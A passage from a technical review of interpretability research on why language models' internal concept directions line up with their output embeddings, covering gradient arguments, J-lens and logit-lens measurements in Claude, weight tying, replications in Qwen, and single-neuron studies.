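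Attention makes this alignment harder to explain. When the model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", the fact reaches the output four tokens later, through an attention head. If the head multiplies what it copies by a matrix M, the push on the components writing at "Jordan" is Mᵀg. If the head copies "basketball" unchanged, the push is just g. But if M turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), the best vector to write at "Jordan" is (0, 1), at right angles to the output embedding (1, 0). The model predicts equally well with either head, so the loss alone doesn't favor the one that copies without rotating.

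In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a separately published version of his response, Nanda suggests how the lookup at "Jordan" could align with the output embedding of "basketball" even though the loss doesn't directly push it to. In some contexts "basketball" is the next token, so a component that writes directly to the output has to use a direction close to that embedding. If the lookup at "Jordan" uses the same direction, it will be close to the embedding too. This explanation therefore depends on the argument from reuse to show why components that the loss doesn't align directly would share a direction with those it does.

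He also points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single output token only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that the rest of the J-lens's advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. This may mean that layers acting at the same position change the output directions less than the attention heads that carry information to later positions. However, Gurnee and colleagues inspected the results by eye and found even the single-token version better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

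### The same push under other training objectives

If the loss is what makes the updates point toward the output embedding, a different loss might make them point in another direction. Ruscio and Thompson's outer-product analysis, which they call anisotropic gradient accumulation, implies that this should be possible only for the matrices that write to the residual stream. Updates to the matrices that read from the stream should follow its activations whatever the objective.

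Ruscio and Thompson tested this by training Pythia-410M for 128 more steps in each of three ways: predicting ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning on preferred chat answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They measured the share of the total weight change that lay in a chosen set of 50 directions and divided it by the share expected from a random change.

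| Objective | Reading matrices, in the stream's main directions | Writing matrices, in the output embeddings' main directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 6.9 | 1.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.5 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.7 | 1.42 |

The reading matrices followed the activations under every objective, as predicted. The higher figure for ordinary text may partly reflect the use of the same dataset for training and for finding the stream's main directions. The writing matrices aligned weakly with the output embeddings, to the same degree in all three branches. Comparing 14 released chat models with their base models gave a similar but weaker pattern, with average ratios of 2.1 for reading and 1.1 for writing.

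The lean was weak even though the gradients were structured. In OLMo-2-1B, the 50 strongest of 2,048 gradient directions contained between 41% and 59% of the variance at the writing matrices. But these directions overlapped with the output embeddings' main directions by only 2.6% to 3.6%, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. Something other than the direct push dominates late in training, and Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the stage of training matters more than the objective. An exception is E5-Mistral-7B, a model fine-tuned to judge which texts are similar. Its writing matrices had a ratio of 1.71, although its fine-tuning objective doesn't involve predicting words.

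The 50 main directions approximate the embeddings of particular words poorly. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the output embeddings of a set of capitals, continents and chemical elements, and in Pythia-410M just over half of the average vector's squared length lay outside the span of the 50 directions. A test based on those directions would miss much of any alignment with these words' embeddings. In two base Llama models, halving the component along the average vector in the output of every writing matrix made the words 20 to 30 times less likely, while doing the same along random directions had almost no effect. Since the edit covered every layer, it doesn't show whether the middle layers write along output embeddings or only the last few do.

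### A theorem about the last step

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that training can align a model's final vectors with its output embeddings. Their simplified language has m yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each token stands for one complete combination of values, so "king" and "queen" differ only in "female". A context fixes the values of some concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but not "female". The probability of the next token depends only on the values the context fixes.

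The model consists of two lookup tables. One maps each set of fixed concepts to a context vector f, and the other maps each token to an output embedding g. A softmax over the inner products ⟨f, g⟩ gives the token probabilities. A concept is linear on the output side if switching it on always moves g in the same direction. For example, g(queen) − g(king) would be parallel to g(woman) − g(man).

One of their results follows from the probabilities alone. The inner product of g(queen) − g(king) with the context vector f is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". Suppose these odds equal the odds of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves "female" open. Then g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) have the same inner product with every such f, so they are identical within the space these vectors span. The assumption is strong, because in real text the odds of "female"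 depend on the rest of the sentence. The result also doesn't cover directions outside that space.

The other result concerns gradient descent. Let f₁ be the vector for contexts that fix "female" as true, f₀ the vector for contexts that fix it as false, and Δ the difference between the output embeddings of one pair of tokens. Since the wrong token should have a probability of zero, training has to make ⟨Δ, f₁⟩ as large as possible and ⟨Δ, f₀⟩ as negative as possible. Jiang and colleagues express this as a loss, added up over all the pairs:

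sum of (e^−⟨Δ, f₁⟩ + e^⟨Δ, f₀⟩)

If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent eventually makes all the Δs parallel. If gradient descent trains both tables, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the Δs also become parallel to f₁ − f₀, so the context and the output embeddings come to use the same direction for "female".

The mechanism resembles the writer–reader model. With a single pair of tokens, the vectors change at the rates

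dΔ/dt = s(f₁ − f₀)

d(f₁ − f₀)/dt = 2sΔ

where s = e^−⟨Δ, f₁⟩, which shrinks as the predictions improve. Each side moves towards the other. Solving the equations for a starting length of 1 shows that the cosine reaches 0.90 when the wrong token is 23% as likely as the right one, and 0.99 when it is 0.7% as likely. If the vectors start with a length of 3, the cosine at that second point is only 0.61. So alignment again depends on small starting weights. The final direction lies halfway between the two starting directions, which means that the output embeddings adapt to the contexts as much as the contexts adapt to them.

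In simulations with three to seven concepts, a concept's direction in the final vectors and its direction in the output embedding had average cosines between 0.97 and 0.99, even though the simulated concepts weren't independent. Jiang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The difference between its final vectors for French and Spanish passages matched the difference between its output embeddings for French and Spanish words better than it matched unrelated concepts, but the match was much weaker than in the simulations.

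Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, studied a related problem without assuming yes-or-no concepts. When the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent on the next-token loss fits the relative frequencies of the tokens that follow each context, and keeps increasing the weights in the direction that best separates those tokens from the ones that never follow. The simplest condition he gives that guarantees both are possible is having more dimensions than distinct contexts, but a language model sees far more contexts than it has dimensions.

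For the "basketball" puzzle, the main gap in Jiang and colleagues' theorem is that its context vector is the final residual stream. The theorem doesn't model intermediate layers or circuits. A model could satisfy it while using unrelated directions until the last few layers, which would then translate them. The theorem also assumes that every context that fixes the same concepts gets the same vector, so it takes for granted that the neurons for Michael Jordan and those for LeBron James use the same direction. It supports a link between the final stream and the output embeddings, but extending that link to earlier layers requires an argument based on the residual connection.

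### Choosing how to compare the two directions

Jiang and colleagues measure alignment with ordinary angles, but a linear change to the final stream, with a matching change to the output embeddings, can alter those angles without changing any prediction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) therefore looked for a way to connect the stream and the embeddings that respects what the concepts mean.

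*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates two definitions of a concept's direction, one for the output embedding and one for the residual stream. In the output embedding, it is the direction shared by differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". In the residual stream, it is a change to the final vector that makes the concept more likely without affecting "causally separable" concepts, which can vary independently of it. For example, gender and language are causally separable because a word can be male or female in either French or English.

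Park, Choe and Veitch define a "causal inner product", under which the output directions of separable concepts are at right angles. A concrete version uses Σ, the covariance matrix of the output embeddings across the vocabulary. This version is equivalent to multiplying every output embedding by Σ^(−1/2) and then using the ordinary inner product, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. An output direction γ corresponds to the stream direction Σ⁻¹γ under this inner product.

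Suppose the output embeddings have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and a concept has the output direction (1, 1). The matching stream direction is (0.25, 1), whose cosine with the output direction is 0.86. Its component along the first axis is small because writing along that axis would change the scores of many other words. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes how a suitable matrix maps both kinds of direction into one space. In this example, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings, multiplying the output direction by Σ^(−1/2) and the stream direction by Σ^(1/2) gives (0.5, 1) for both.

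So a direction can fit the theory exactly without lining up perfectly with the output embedding. Gradient descent might start near the plain output embedding and move towards the corrected direction, since each push subtracts the embeddings of the wrong words to which the model gives probability. In the three-token example, the angle between the push and "basketball" grew from 18 to 38 degrees once "baseball" was the only wrong token with much probability.

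The evidence for this geometry is less clear than the mathematics. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles Park and his co-authors report occur almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so finding two unrelated concepts nearly at right angles is weak evidence that the causal inner product is the correct one.

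### One matrix for input and output

Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which is known as weight tying. When such a model reads "basketball", the residual stream starts with the vector that the model would use to output "basketball". In the writer–reader model, the input and output embeddings then pull the shared direction the same way.

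Weight tying can't be the general explanation, because many large models don't use it, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models. In the version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 between a word's input and output embeddings. Aligning the two matrices with the best rotation raised the average to 0.44, and using the best linear map raised it to 0.57. Training had given the matrices related structures but had not made each word's two vectors point the same way, so the layers in between have to map input directions to output directions.

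When the input and output embedding matrices are tied, the output role has more influence on the shared matrix. After the best linear map, the tied matrix had a cosine of 0.72 with the untied version's output embeddings, compared with 0.53 for its input embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, about 70% of which came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps. One reason to expect an imbalance is that, under the loss formula, each prediction changes the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary, while the input side only changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the text.

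To test whether gradient size causes the output bias, they trained a tied model with input gradients five times as strong. If nothing else had changed, this would have raised the input side's share of the gradient from 30% to about 68%. But by step 10,000, the matrix's cosine with the untied input embeddings rose only from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the output embeddings fell from 0.384 to 0.369. This small effect suggests that gradient size explains only part of the output bias, though each figure comes from a single training run.

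Starting the stream along an output embedding also doesn't make the early layers easier to read. The researchers fitted a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer to the final predictions. At the input layer, its predictions differed from the final ones by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, but the result doesn't support the idea that tying creates a common format from the first layer onward.

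### Concepts that end up as words

Nanda's best guess is that circuits use a concept in many ways, and that one of these is typically to output the word for it, such as "basketball". Attention heads may first have to move the concept to the position where the model outputs the word. The word's output embedding is then one more reader of the concept. If the reuse argument is right that all the readers share a direction, that direction should line up with the output embedding too.

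But the output embedding needs only a positive inner product with the shared direction, or a translation somewhere before the end. If translation took one neuron per token, the largest GPT-2 would need about eight layers' worth of neurons to cover its vocabulary. A linear translation would take much less capacity, since the attention heads of a single layer could together rotate the whole residual stream. But the residual stream already carries an unrotated vector to the output without using any neurons or heads, so alignment is a sensible default, though not necessary.

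Gurnee and colleagues argue more generally that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so its internal computations must eventually lead to words. A format that already matches the vocabulary needs little translation and lets the model report a concept when asked. If this is right, they predict that language models that can generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace, the set of representations that many circuits share.

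Another possible cause is that a language model's inputs and outputs are both mostly words. People have to translate between what they sense and how they move, but for a text model, the simplest solution may be to represent the steps in between with the same tokens. OLMo-1B's input and output embeddings are nearly perpendicular, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea, in which a word keeps one vector from start to finish. But the early layers could still translate the input, and later circuits could share the result.

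Neither suggestion explains why some models that produce only words seem to lack the alignment. In the ordinary transformers that Ruscio and Thompson tested, 15% to 16% of the middle-layer activations' squared length lay in the output embeddings' 50 main directions. The figure was 1% to 3% for Dream, a diffusion model that generates text by gradually removing noise, and 1% for Mamba, which predicts the next token without attention. It was 1.6% for a transformer with random weights. The Mamba result is also hard to reconcile with the gradient explanation, since training pushes Mamba's final vector in the same way. The models also differ in size, normalisation and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

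There is also a selection effect, because the J-lens has no vectors for concepts that take several tokens to spell. Nanda gives the example of "twenty-two" in a model that splits numbers into single digits. The model probably has a direction for this number, but the output embedding of "2" can't distinguish it from twenty-three. If many shared concepts are like this, alignment with output embeddings is common only among the concepts the lens can find.

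### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The gradient explanation and Nanda's point about outputting a concept partly describe the same cause, because the loss pushes writers towards "basketball" only in texts where the model should output it. The input explanation is easier to test separately. One could train a small model on text in which "basketball" appears as usual but is never a prediction target or a possible output. The model would still need the concept to predict other words. If alignment comes from the output, the concept's direction should have no particular relation to the unused output embedding. If it comes from the input, the direction should still be related to the input embedding. The reverse experiment would train the model to predict "basketball" but replace the word with an unfamiliar symbol wherever it appears in the context.

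Training a model with its output embeddings frozen at random values would show whether the internal directions move to match the embeddings or the embeddings move to match them. If the internal directions still line up with the frozen embeddings, then training pressure on the circuits that write those directions is enough to produce the match. If the match largely disappears, then in ordinary training the output embeddings must adapt to directions the circuits already use.

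It is harder to tell whether the alignment persists because it is useful or only because early gradients created it. One could take a trained model, rotate the stream in its first half along with all the weights that use it, and insert a trainable matrix that undoes the rotation before the second half. The predictions would stay the same, but the early directions would no longer match the output embeddings. Further training should gradually restore the match if having to translate puts the model at a disadvantage, and should leave the rotated arrangement in place if the match is only a leftover from early training.

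Gurnee and colleagues' prediction suggests comparing multimodal models that read images but write only text with those that also generate images. If shared directions depend on a model's actions, only the models that generate images should have directions that line up with image outputs. If they depend on its inputs, the models that write only text should also have shared visual directions, even for details they never have to describe.

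## How closely internal directions match output embeddings in trained models

The gradient explanation predicts that circuits write along the J-lens vectors of their own layer, which need not match the output embeddings. Measurements of how closely they match seem to conflict. In Claude, the average cosine with the output embeddings is about 0.7 a little past the middle of the model, while studies of other models report angles close to 90 degrees (cosines near 0) at similar depths. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things.

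### J-lens vectors and output embeddings

The logit lens uses the output embeddings as its vectors at every layer. Comparing them with J-lens vectors shows how far the average effect of the later layers rotates each embedding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers by depth from 0 to 100 and averaging the cosine over the whole vocabulary. Up to about layer 33, the two sets of vectors are nearly at right angles. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine rises from near zero to about 0.7, and it approaches one in the last few layers.

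Part of this alignment comes from the architecture. Because each block adds its output to the stream, a J-lens vector equals the output embedding u plus a correction c, the average effect of all the later blocks. If c is as long as u and at right angles to it, the J-lens vector's cosine with u is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a cosine of 0.7 can mean that the later blocks change the embedding by as much as its own length. An untrained transformer whose blocks add very little would have cosines near one at every layer, even though it has no concepts. So a cosine of 0.7 doesn't show that training created the alignment, or that the model ever writes along these vectors.

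The tuned lens is another reason to be careful with such cosines. In the first third of Claude, its vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 with the output embeddings, yet the lens extracts almost no information from the residual stream there. Its linear part hardly changes its input, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from a constant term that does not depend on the text.

Logit lens readings of the stream are better evidence. On one prompt, Claude has to think of Mars as an intermediate step to answer "red". As depth increases, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". So in the upper layers, the stream seems to hold an intermediate concept partly along its own output embedding, even when the model isn't about to output the word.

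On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept changed Claude's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens vector did. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors in all three sizes of Claude. The gradient explanation predicts these results, but they would also be expected because Gurnee and colleagues' method for constructing J-lens vectors selects directions for their effect on the output.

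### Neurons and heads that use these vectors

Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly Claude's MLP blocks respond to J-lens vectors. They fed each block one J-lens vector at a time, scaled to length 1, with nothing else in the stream, and divided the length of the block's output by the median output length for random directions. The ratio is about 1 before layer 38, rises to about 10, and falls again in the last layers. For the directions that single neurons write, it stays near 1 in every layer. A real stream contains much more than one direction, and the researchers describe the measure as a first approximation.

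They also compared individual neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They sorted the features by how sharply the J-lens maps each one onto a few tokens, and took six samples of 2,000, from the sharpest 1% to the bottom half. For each neuron, they found the feature that its reading vector most resembles. If the matches were spread evenly, each sample would account for 17% of neurons. Just past layer 38, the sharpest features account for up to 42% and the bottom half for only 6%. Writing vectors follow the same order, but the difference peaks in the later part of the middle layers. Many neurons therefore seem to read these directions as soon as they become available, while writing to them is most common closer to the model's output.

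A version of the test without autoencoders gave a more modest result. It compared each neuron with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers. In the middle layers, 60 to 65% of neurons were closest to a J-lens vector, against the 50% expected by chance. In earlier layers, about 15% were.

Some attention heads specialise in moving J-lens vectors between positions. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues ranked middle-layer heads by how much they amplify J-lens vectors and by whether the copy of each vector resembles the original more than it resembles the other J-lens vectors, then picked the top 1% on both. The second criterion matters because a head's copying matrix could amplify the vectors but scramble them, so that the copy of "basketball" resembles "Chicago". Heads picked in the same way for ordinary autoencoder features, or for the directions that neurons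 write, scored much lower.

The researchers set the outputs of these heads to zero and checked how many of the top 25 J-lens tokens at each position stayed in the top 25. At the worst-affected layers, 67% stayed, compared with 86% when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another test, they added the J-lens vector for a concept to the stream during the user's message and later asked the model what had been put into its activations. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all heads intact and in 9% with these heads removed. Removing random heads didn't lower the rate.

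In the Michael Jordan example, the loss alone doesn't favour a head that copies "basketball" without rotating it, but Claude has heads that keep each J-lens vector recognisable. When these heads do the copying, the push towards an output embedding at "of" can reach the neurons that write at "Jordan" with its direction largely unchanged.

### How much of the response is built in

J-lens vectors are calculated from effects on later layers, so we should expect later layers to respond to them. To see how large this effect could be, suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions, and the later layers multiply signals by 10 along ten of them and leave the other 990 unchanged. A random vector of length 1 comes out with a length of about 1.4. If we first multiply a random vector by the transposed Jacobian, as the J-lens does with output embeddings, and rescale it to length 1, about half of its squared length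 lies in the ten sensitive dimensions. It then comes out with a length of about 7.1, five times as long, even though it has nothing to do with any word.

In one of two relevant controls, Gurnee and colleagues applied a single random rotation to all the J-lens vectors and looked for attention heads that relay the rotated set. They found none that did so comparably well. The rotation preserves the angles between the vectors, so the result can't be due to the vectors resembling one another. But it also removes their connection to the later layers, and it would do the same to the wordless vectors in the example, so this control doesn't answer the circularity objection. A better control would rotate the output embeddings and then multiply them by the same Jacobian.

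The autoencoder is a better control because it doesn't use later layers. The researchers sorted its features by kurtosis, which depends on the shape of the distribution of a feature's token scores, not their size, so a feature can't reach the top group just by having a large effect. Early in the middle layers, the next MLP block responded even more strongly to the top group than to the J-lens vectors, which is hard to explain if the response came only from how the J-lens selects its vectors. The sorting still uses the Jacobian and the output embeddings, though, so the control isn't fully independent.

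Writing vectors largely avoid the problem. The average Jacobian at a layer describes what later layers do, while the neurons that write to that layer come before it. Their preference for features that the J-lens maps onto a few tokens is therefore not built into the method in the same way. But this preference supports the argument less well because it is greatest late in the middle layers, where J-lens vectors are already close to output embeddings and the model is preparing its next word.

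Gurnee and colleagues also found similar vectors without using gradients. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the activations just before it would appear. They then subtracted the average over all the words and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. The result is the standard linear detector, Σ⁻¹δ, for contexts in which the model is about to say the word. For single-token concepts, these vectors worked about as well as J-lens vectors for both reading and swapping concepts. The causal role of such directions therefore doesn't depend on using gradients to find them. However, both methods start from words, so the directions' link to words does depend on how they were found.

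These results support the claim that many components read and write the directions that the J-lens finds. The figure of ten is less informative, because nobody knows how much of it a vector that doesn't correspond to a word would reach.

### A partial replication in Qwen

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on it. Nanda's response in Dehaene and colleagues reports a replication that he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed a J-lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens, while Anthropic used a thousand passages. Anthropic's tests suggest that ten passages work almost as well.

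Several results carried over, but those for poetry, arithmetic and two-step facts did not. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and swapped its J-lens vector for another item's, the model's answer moved only weakly towards the new item. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while it did something else had a moderate effect on what the J-lens showed. The J-lens also recovered intermediate concepts in prompts that involved other languages or misspelled words, and swaps worked in the multilingual prompts.

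The structure across layers was less clear in Qwen than in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues had compared layers by checking whether J-lens vectors that are similar to each other in one layer are also similar in another. Claude's layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle, and the last few layers. Qwen's formed four or five overlapping bands. This comparison ignores rotations, so "basketball" may not keep one direction even within Claude's clear middle block. The vectors for all the words could rotate together between layers while keeping their positions relative to one another.

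Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the MLP response, the neuron connections, the attention heads or the cosines between lenses, so for now the evidence that a model's weights favour these directions comes only from Claude. He accepts the paper's main claim but isn't convinced of every detail about the structure of the J-space. He suspects that some of the evidence for that structure has other explanations or won't hold in other models.

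### Single neurons barely point at a word

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examines the smallest components that write to a model's residual stream, which are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Each adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled up or down. Most of the measurements come from a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and one matrix for both input and output embeddings. The components' vectors carry almost no information about words through most of this model and first do better than chance at layer 8. Even a useful vector, read by itself, narrows the answer only to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

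Oskin then took the components that contribute most to a prediction and compared the vector each one wrote with the direction that raises the predicted token's score. A typical contributor's vector had a cosine of 0.07 with this direction. The same vectors had a cosine of about zero with the direction for a different prediction's token, so the 0.07 isn't just noise. The sum of the contributors' vectors had a cosine of 0.45 with the predicted token's direction. The individual vectors hardly resembled one another, with an average cosine of 0.004.

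These numbers fit the accumulation argument. If two writers each have a cosine of 0.07 with an output embedding and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.07², or about 0.005. The sum of 41 such vectors, equal in length and at right angles to one another, has a cosine of 0.45 with the embedding. The cosine of the real sum grows somewhat more slowly than it would if all components contributed equally, because a few strong ones dominate the sum.

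The accumulation argument predicts that training brings each writer close to the output embedding, but in Oskin's model the writers never get close. This is a problem for the simple picture in which every neuron that recognises Michael Jordan writes the same "basketball" vector. More plausibly, groups of neurons write a concept together, and most of each neuron's output points in other directions. The summed outputs of two groups could still partly align. If the sums for Jordan and LeBron James each have a cosine of 0.45 with the embedding, and the rest of each sum is unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.20. It would be higher if the sums shared other components.

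The same picture may explain why Claude's MLP blocks respond so weakly to what single neurons write. Suppose a neuron's writing vector has a cosine of 0.07 with a direction to which the next block responds ten times as strongly as usual, and the block responds as usual to the rest of the vector. If the two responses are at right angles, the total is √(0.07² × 100 + 1), or about 1.2 times the usual response. So neurons could jointly write a direction to which the next block responds strongly, even if the measured ratio for each neuron is near 1.

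In models other than the 12-layer one, middle and late layers differ less sharply. Oskin checked how often the predicted token was among the 100 tokens that a contributing component promotes most. Depending on the model, this happened at 5 to 11 times the baseline rate in the last quarter of the layers and at 1.3 to 5.5 times the baseline rate in the middle. So in some models, some middle-layer components also tend to promote the tokens they help to predict.

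Neurons' reading vectors match the directions that represent tokens at their own layer better than they match the vocabulary's embeddings. Oskin built a table with a vector for each token at each layer, by placing the token at the same position in many contexts and averaging the input to the MLP block. The tokens whose vectors best match a neuron's reading vector should be the ones that activate it most. With the layer's own table, the eight closest matches recovered 58.9% of the true top eight. With the vocabulary's embeddings, they recovered 7%, compared with 1.6% by chance. Oskin also used the output embeddings to predict how strongly one component in the middle layers drives another. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.02 with the real strengths, compared with 0.28 when he used the table for the receiving component's layer.

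Components in this model therefore share directions within a layer, but these directions are mostly not the output embeddings. That supports Nanda's claim of one direction per layer more than the link to output embeddings. The table averages what a layer receives when the token itself is in the text, so it doesn't test how the model represents "basketball" when the text only implies it.

Oskin also inserted new writing vectors into the model and followed them to the output. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its original direction by the end, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. This pattern resembles the cosines in Claude, but Oskin used a much smaller model and added vectors instead of calculating gradients.

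### Computing away from the prediction

Oskin's related paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), argues that models benefit from keeping their working directions away from the output. He trained nine models of this kind, five of which reached normal quality. For every attention and MLP block, he applied the unembedding matrix to what the block wrote and measured the angle between the resulting token scores and the model's final scores at that position. A block that writes the answer directly would have a small angle.

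Attention's angles were between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. The MLP blocks' angles were about 85 degrees through most of the model, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. On average, the final prediction became the logit lens's top token and stayed there from layer 9.2, though at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. The late MLP blocks mostly added the answer as new content rather than rotating what was already in the stream. From layer 8 to layer 11, the best possible rotation explained only 38% of the change in the stream, and the stream grew to 1.74 times its length, which a rotation can't do.

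Oskin attributes the large angles to attention, which averages vectors from several positions. If those vectors contained each position's prediction, the predictions would blur together. To test this, he rotated the vectors towards the output. A rotation of 10 degrees raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and one of 20 degrees raised it 84 times as much. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because even a random rotation of that size damages the model badly. When he prevented attention from mixing positions, the two kinds of rotation did about equal damage, so the extra harm came from the mixing.

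Another experiment penalised every layer during training for differing from the model's final probabilities. The angle halfway through the model fell from 75 to 15 degrees, but the model got much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19 to 28. A penalty on the angle alone left perplexity at about 19.5, but the contributions of the MLP and attention blocks then became very large and mostly cancelled out. The MLP blocks together added about 9,100 points to the answer's score, compared with about 255 in the normal model, and the attention blocks subtracted about 8,100.

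These experiments test whether the layers should represent the current prediction early, not whether a concept should lie along its own output embedding. At "Jordan", for example, the likely next token might be a comma or "was". A neuron that writes "basketball" exactly along the output embedding of "basketball" would then be almost at right angles to the final scores at that position, so it would score as far from the output on Oskin's measure.

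The unembedding matrix can't literally discard most of the stream, though he describes such content as lying in directions that it discards. His models have 50,257 output embeddings in 768 dimensions, which normally span the whole space. When they do, any change to the final stream changes some token's score, even if it barely affects the predicted token's score.

Oskin found that the whole arrangement of concept directions turns by about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.87) from one layer to the next. If the turns in different layers are unrelated, after five layers a concept's direction has a cosine of about 0.5 with the original. He fitted a single rotation to the residual stream in general, without using the concepts, and it predicted their arrangement in the next layer with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Assuming that the concepts don't move gave 0.76. The concepts therefore seem to turn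 largely together. Such turning fits Nanda's restriction to one direction per layer and would explain why the logit lens gets worse with distance from the output.

Oskin also trained models with a fixed random rotation in the middle of the stream and a penalty that kept the early layers away from the output. Seven of eight reached normal quality, and the choice of rotation made no difference, so a model doesn't need its early directions to match the output embeddings. This isn't evidence against the gradient explanation, because the gradients also pass backwards through the rotation and would push early writers towards rotated embeddings. A J-lens would take the rotation into account.

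### Where the stream varies most

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used whole activations from much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, Guda measured the angle between the output embedding of the model's predicted token and the main axes of variation, which are the directions along which the residual stream differs most between prompts.

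Guda used three sets of prompts: questions with fixed answers such as "Yes" or "B", openings of stories, and a mix of languages, code and mathematics. In ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged over all layers was 84 degrees for the questions, 87 for the stories and 86 for the mixed set. At the last layer it fell to about 73, 82 and 81 degrees. Guda concludes that models keep most of their variation away from the predicted token's embedding, so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of the next token.

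Angles this large are close to what chance would give. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically 89 degrees from any one axis and 87 degrees from the space that ten axes span. The predicted token's embedding is therefore about as close to the main axes as a random direction, or slightly closer. If training separated the two, the angles should be larger than chance would give, so this result isn't evidence that it does. The result does show that the directions of greatest variation are a poor guide to the next token.

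The measurement also provides little evidence about concepts other than the predicted token. If a question's answer is "Yes", it measures the angle between the residual stream and the embedding of "Yes", whether the question is about arithmetic or geography. The concepts the model used to find the answer could all lie along their own output embeddings without affecting that angle much.

### Whether the measurements conflict

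The table lists the main results. Each row covers a different object, and only the first compares a word's internal direction with that word's own output embedding.

| What is compared | Before the last layers | At or near the end |
|---|---|---|
| A word's J-lens vector with its output embedding (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Cosine near 0 in the first third, about 0.7 at layer 58 of 100 | Cosine near 1 |
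| One component's writing vector with output embeddings (12-layer model) | No better than chance before layer 8 | Typical contributor 0.07 from the predicted token's direction, in cosine; sum 0.45 |
| One MLP block's effect on token scores with the final scores (12-layer models) | About 85 degrees | About 55 degrees |
| Main axes of variation with the predicted token's embedding (ten larger models) | 84 to 87 degrees, averaged over all layers | 73 to 82 degrees |

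A whole activation would be almost at right angles to any one concept's vector even if every concept matched its vector exactly. In Claude, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the stream's variance. If they are at right angles to each other and share a tenth of the stream's squared length equally, each has a cosine of √(0.1/25) ≈ 0.06 with the whole stream, which is an angle of about 86 degrees. The large angles in the last two rows therefore don't contradict the first.

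The second row is a more serious challenge because it concerns the writers. It doesn't contradict the first row, since a J-lens vector describes what later layers do with a direction, not what any neuron writes. These can differ even in theory, because for bell-shaped activations the average gradient points along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that best detects a concept, while the writers have to add δ. In practice, even that relation is only approximate. If it held exactly, the average gradient of a layer would be identical to the best linear fit to what the layer writes. Oskin found a cosine of 0.44 between the two on real activations and 0.98 on artificial bell-shaped ones.

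None of these studies directly tests Nanda's explanation. A direct test would add up the vectors the model writes for "basketball", separately for texts about Jordan and texts about LeBron, and compare both sums with the J-lens vector and output embedding of "basketball" at each layer. Embeddings of other sports would provide a baseline. The closest evidence is that swapping J-lens vectors changes the answers to questions that only imply a concept, and that the logit lens can detect "Mars" in the upper layers.

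Gurnee and colleagues disagree with Oskin about whether matching the output embeddings helps the model. Gurnee and colleagues think a format close to the vocabulary is convenient because it needs little translation. Oskin thinks keeping concepts away from the output embeddings protects the prediction. Both can be right at different depths. Suppose "basketball" has a 0.01% probability of coming right after "Jordan", and storing the concept along its output embedding adds 3 points to its score. The probability rises to about 0.2%, which increases the loss on the actual next token by only about 0.002. Twenty-five such concepts would raise the loss by about 0.05, enough for training to correct. The model could avoid this by keeping concepts partly away from their output embeddings until it needs the words, or by cancelling the unwanted scores in its last layers.

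## When in training the directions form

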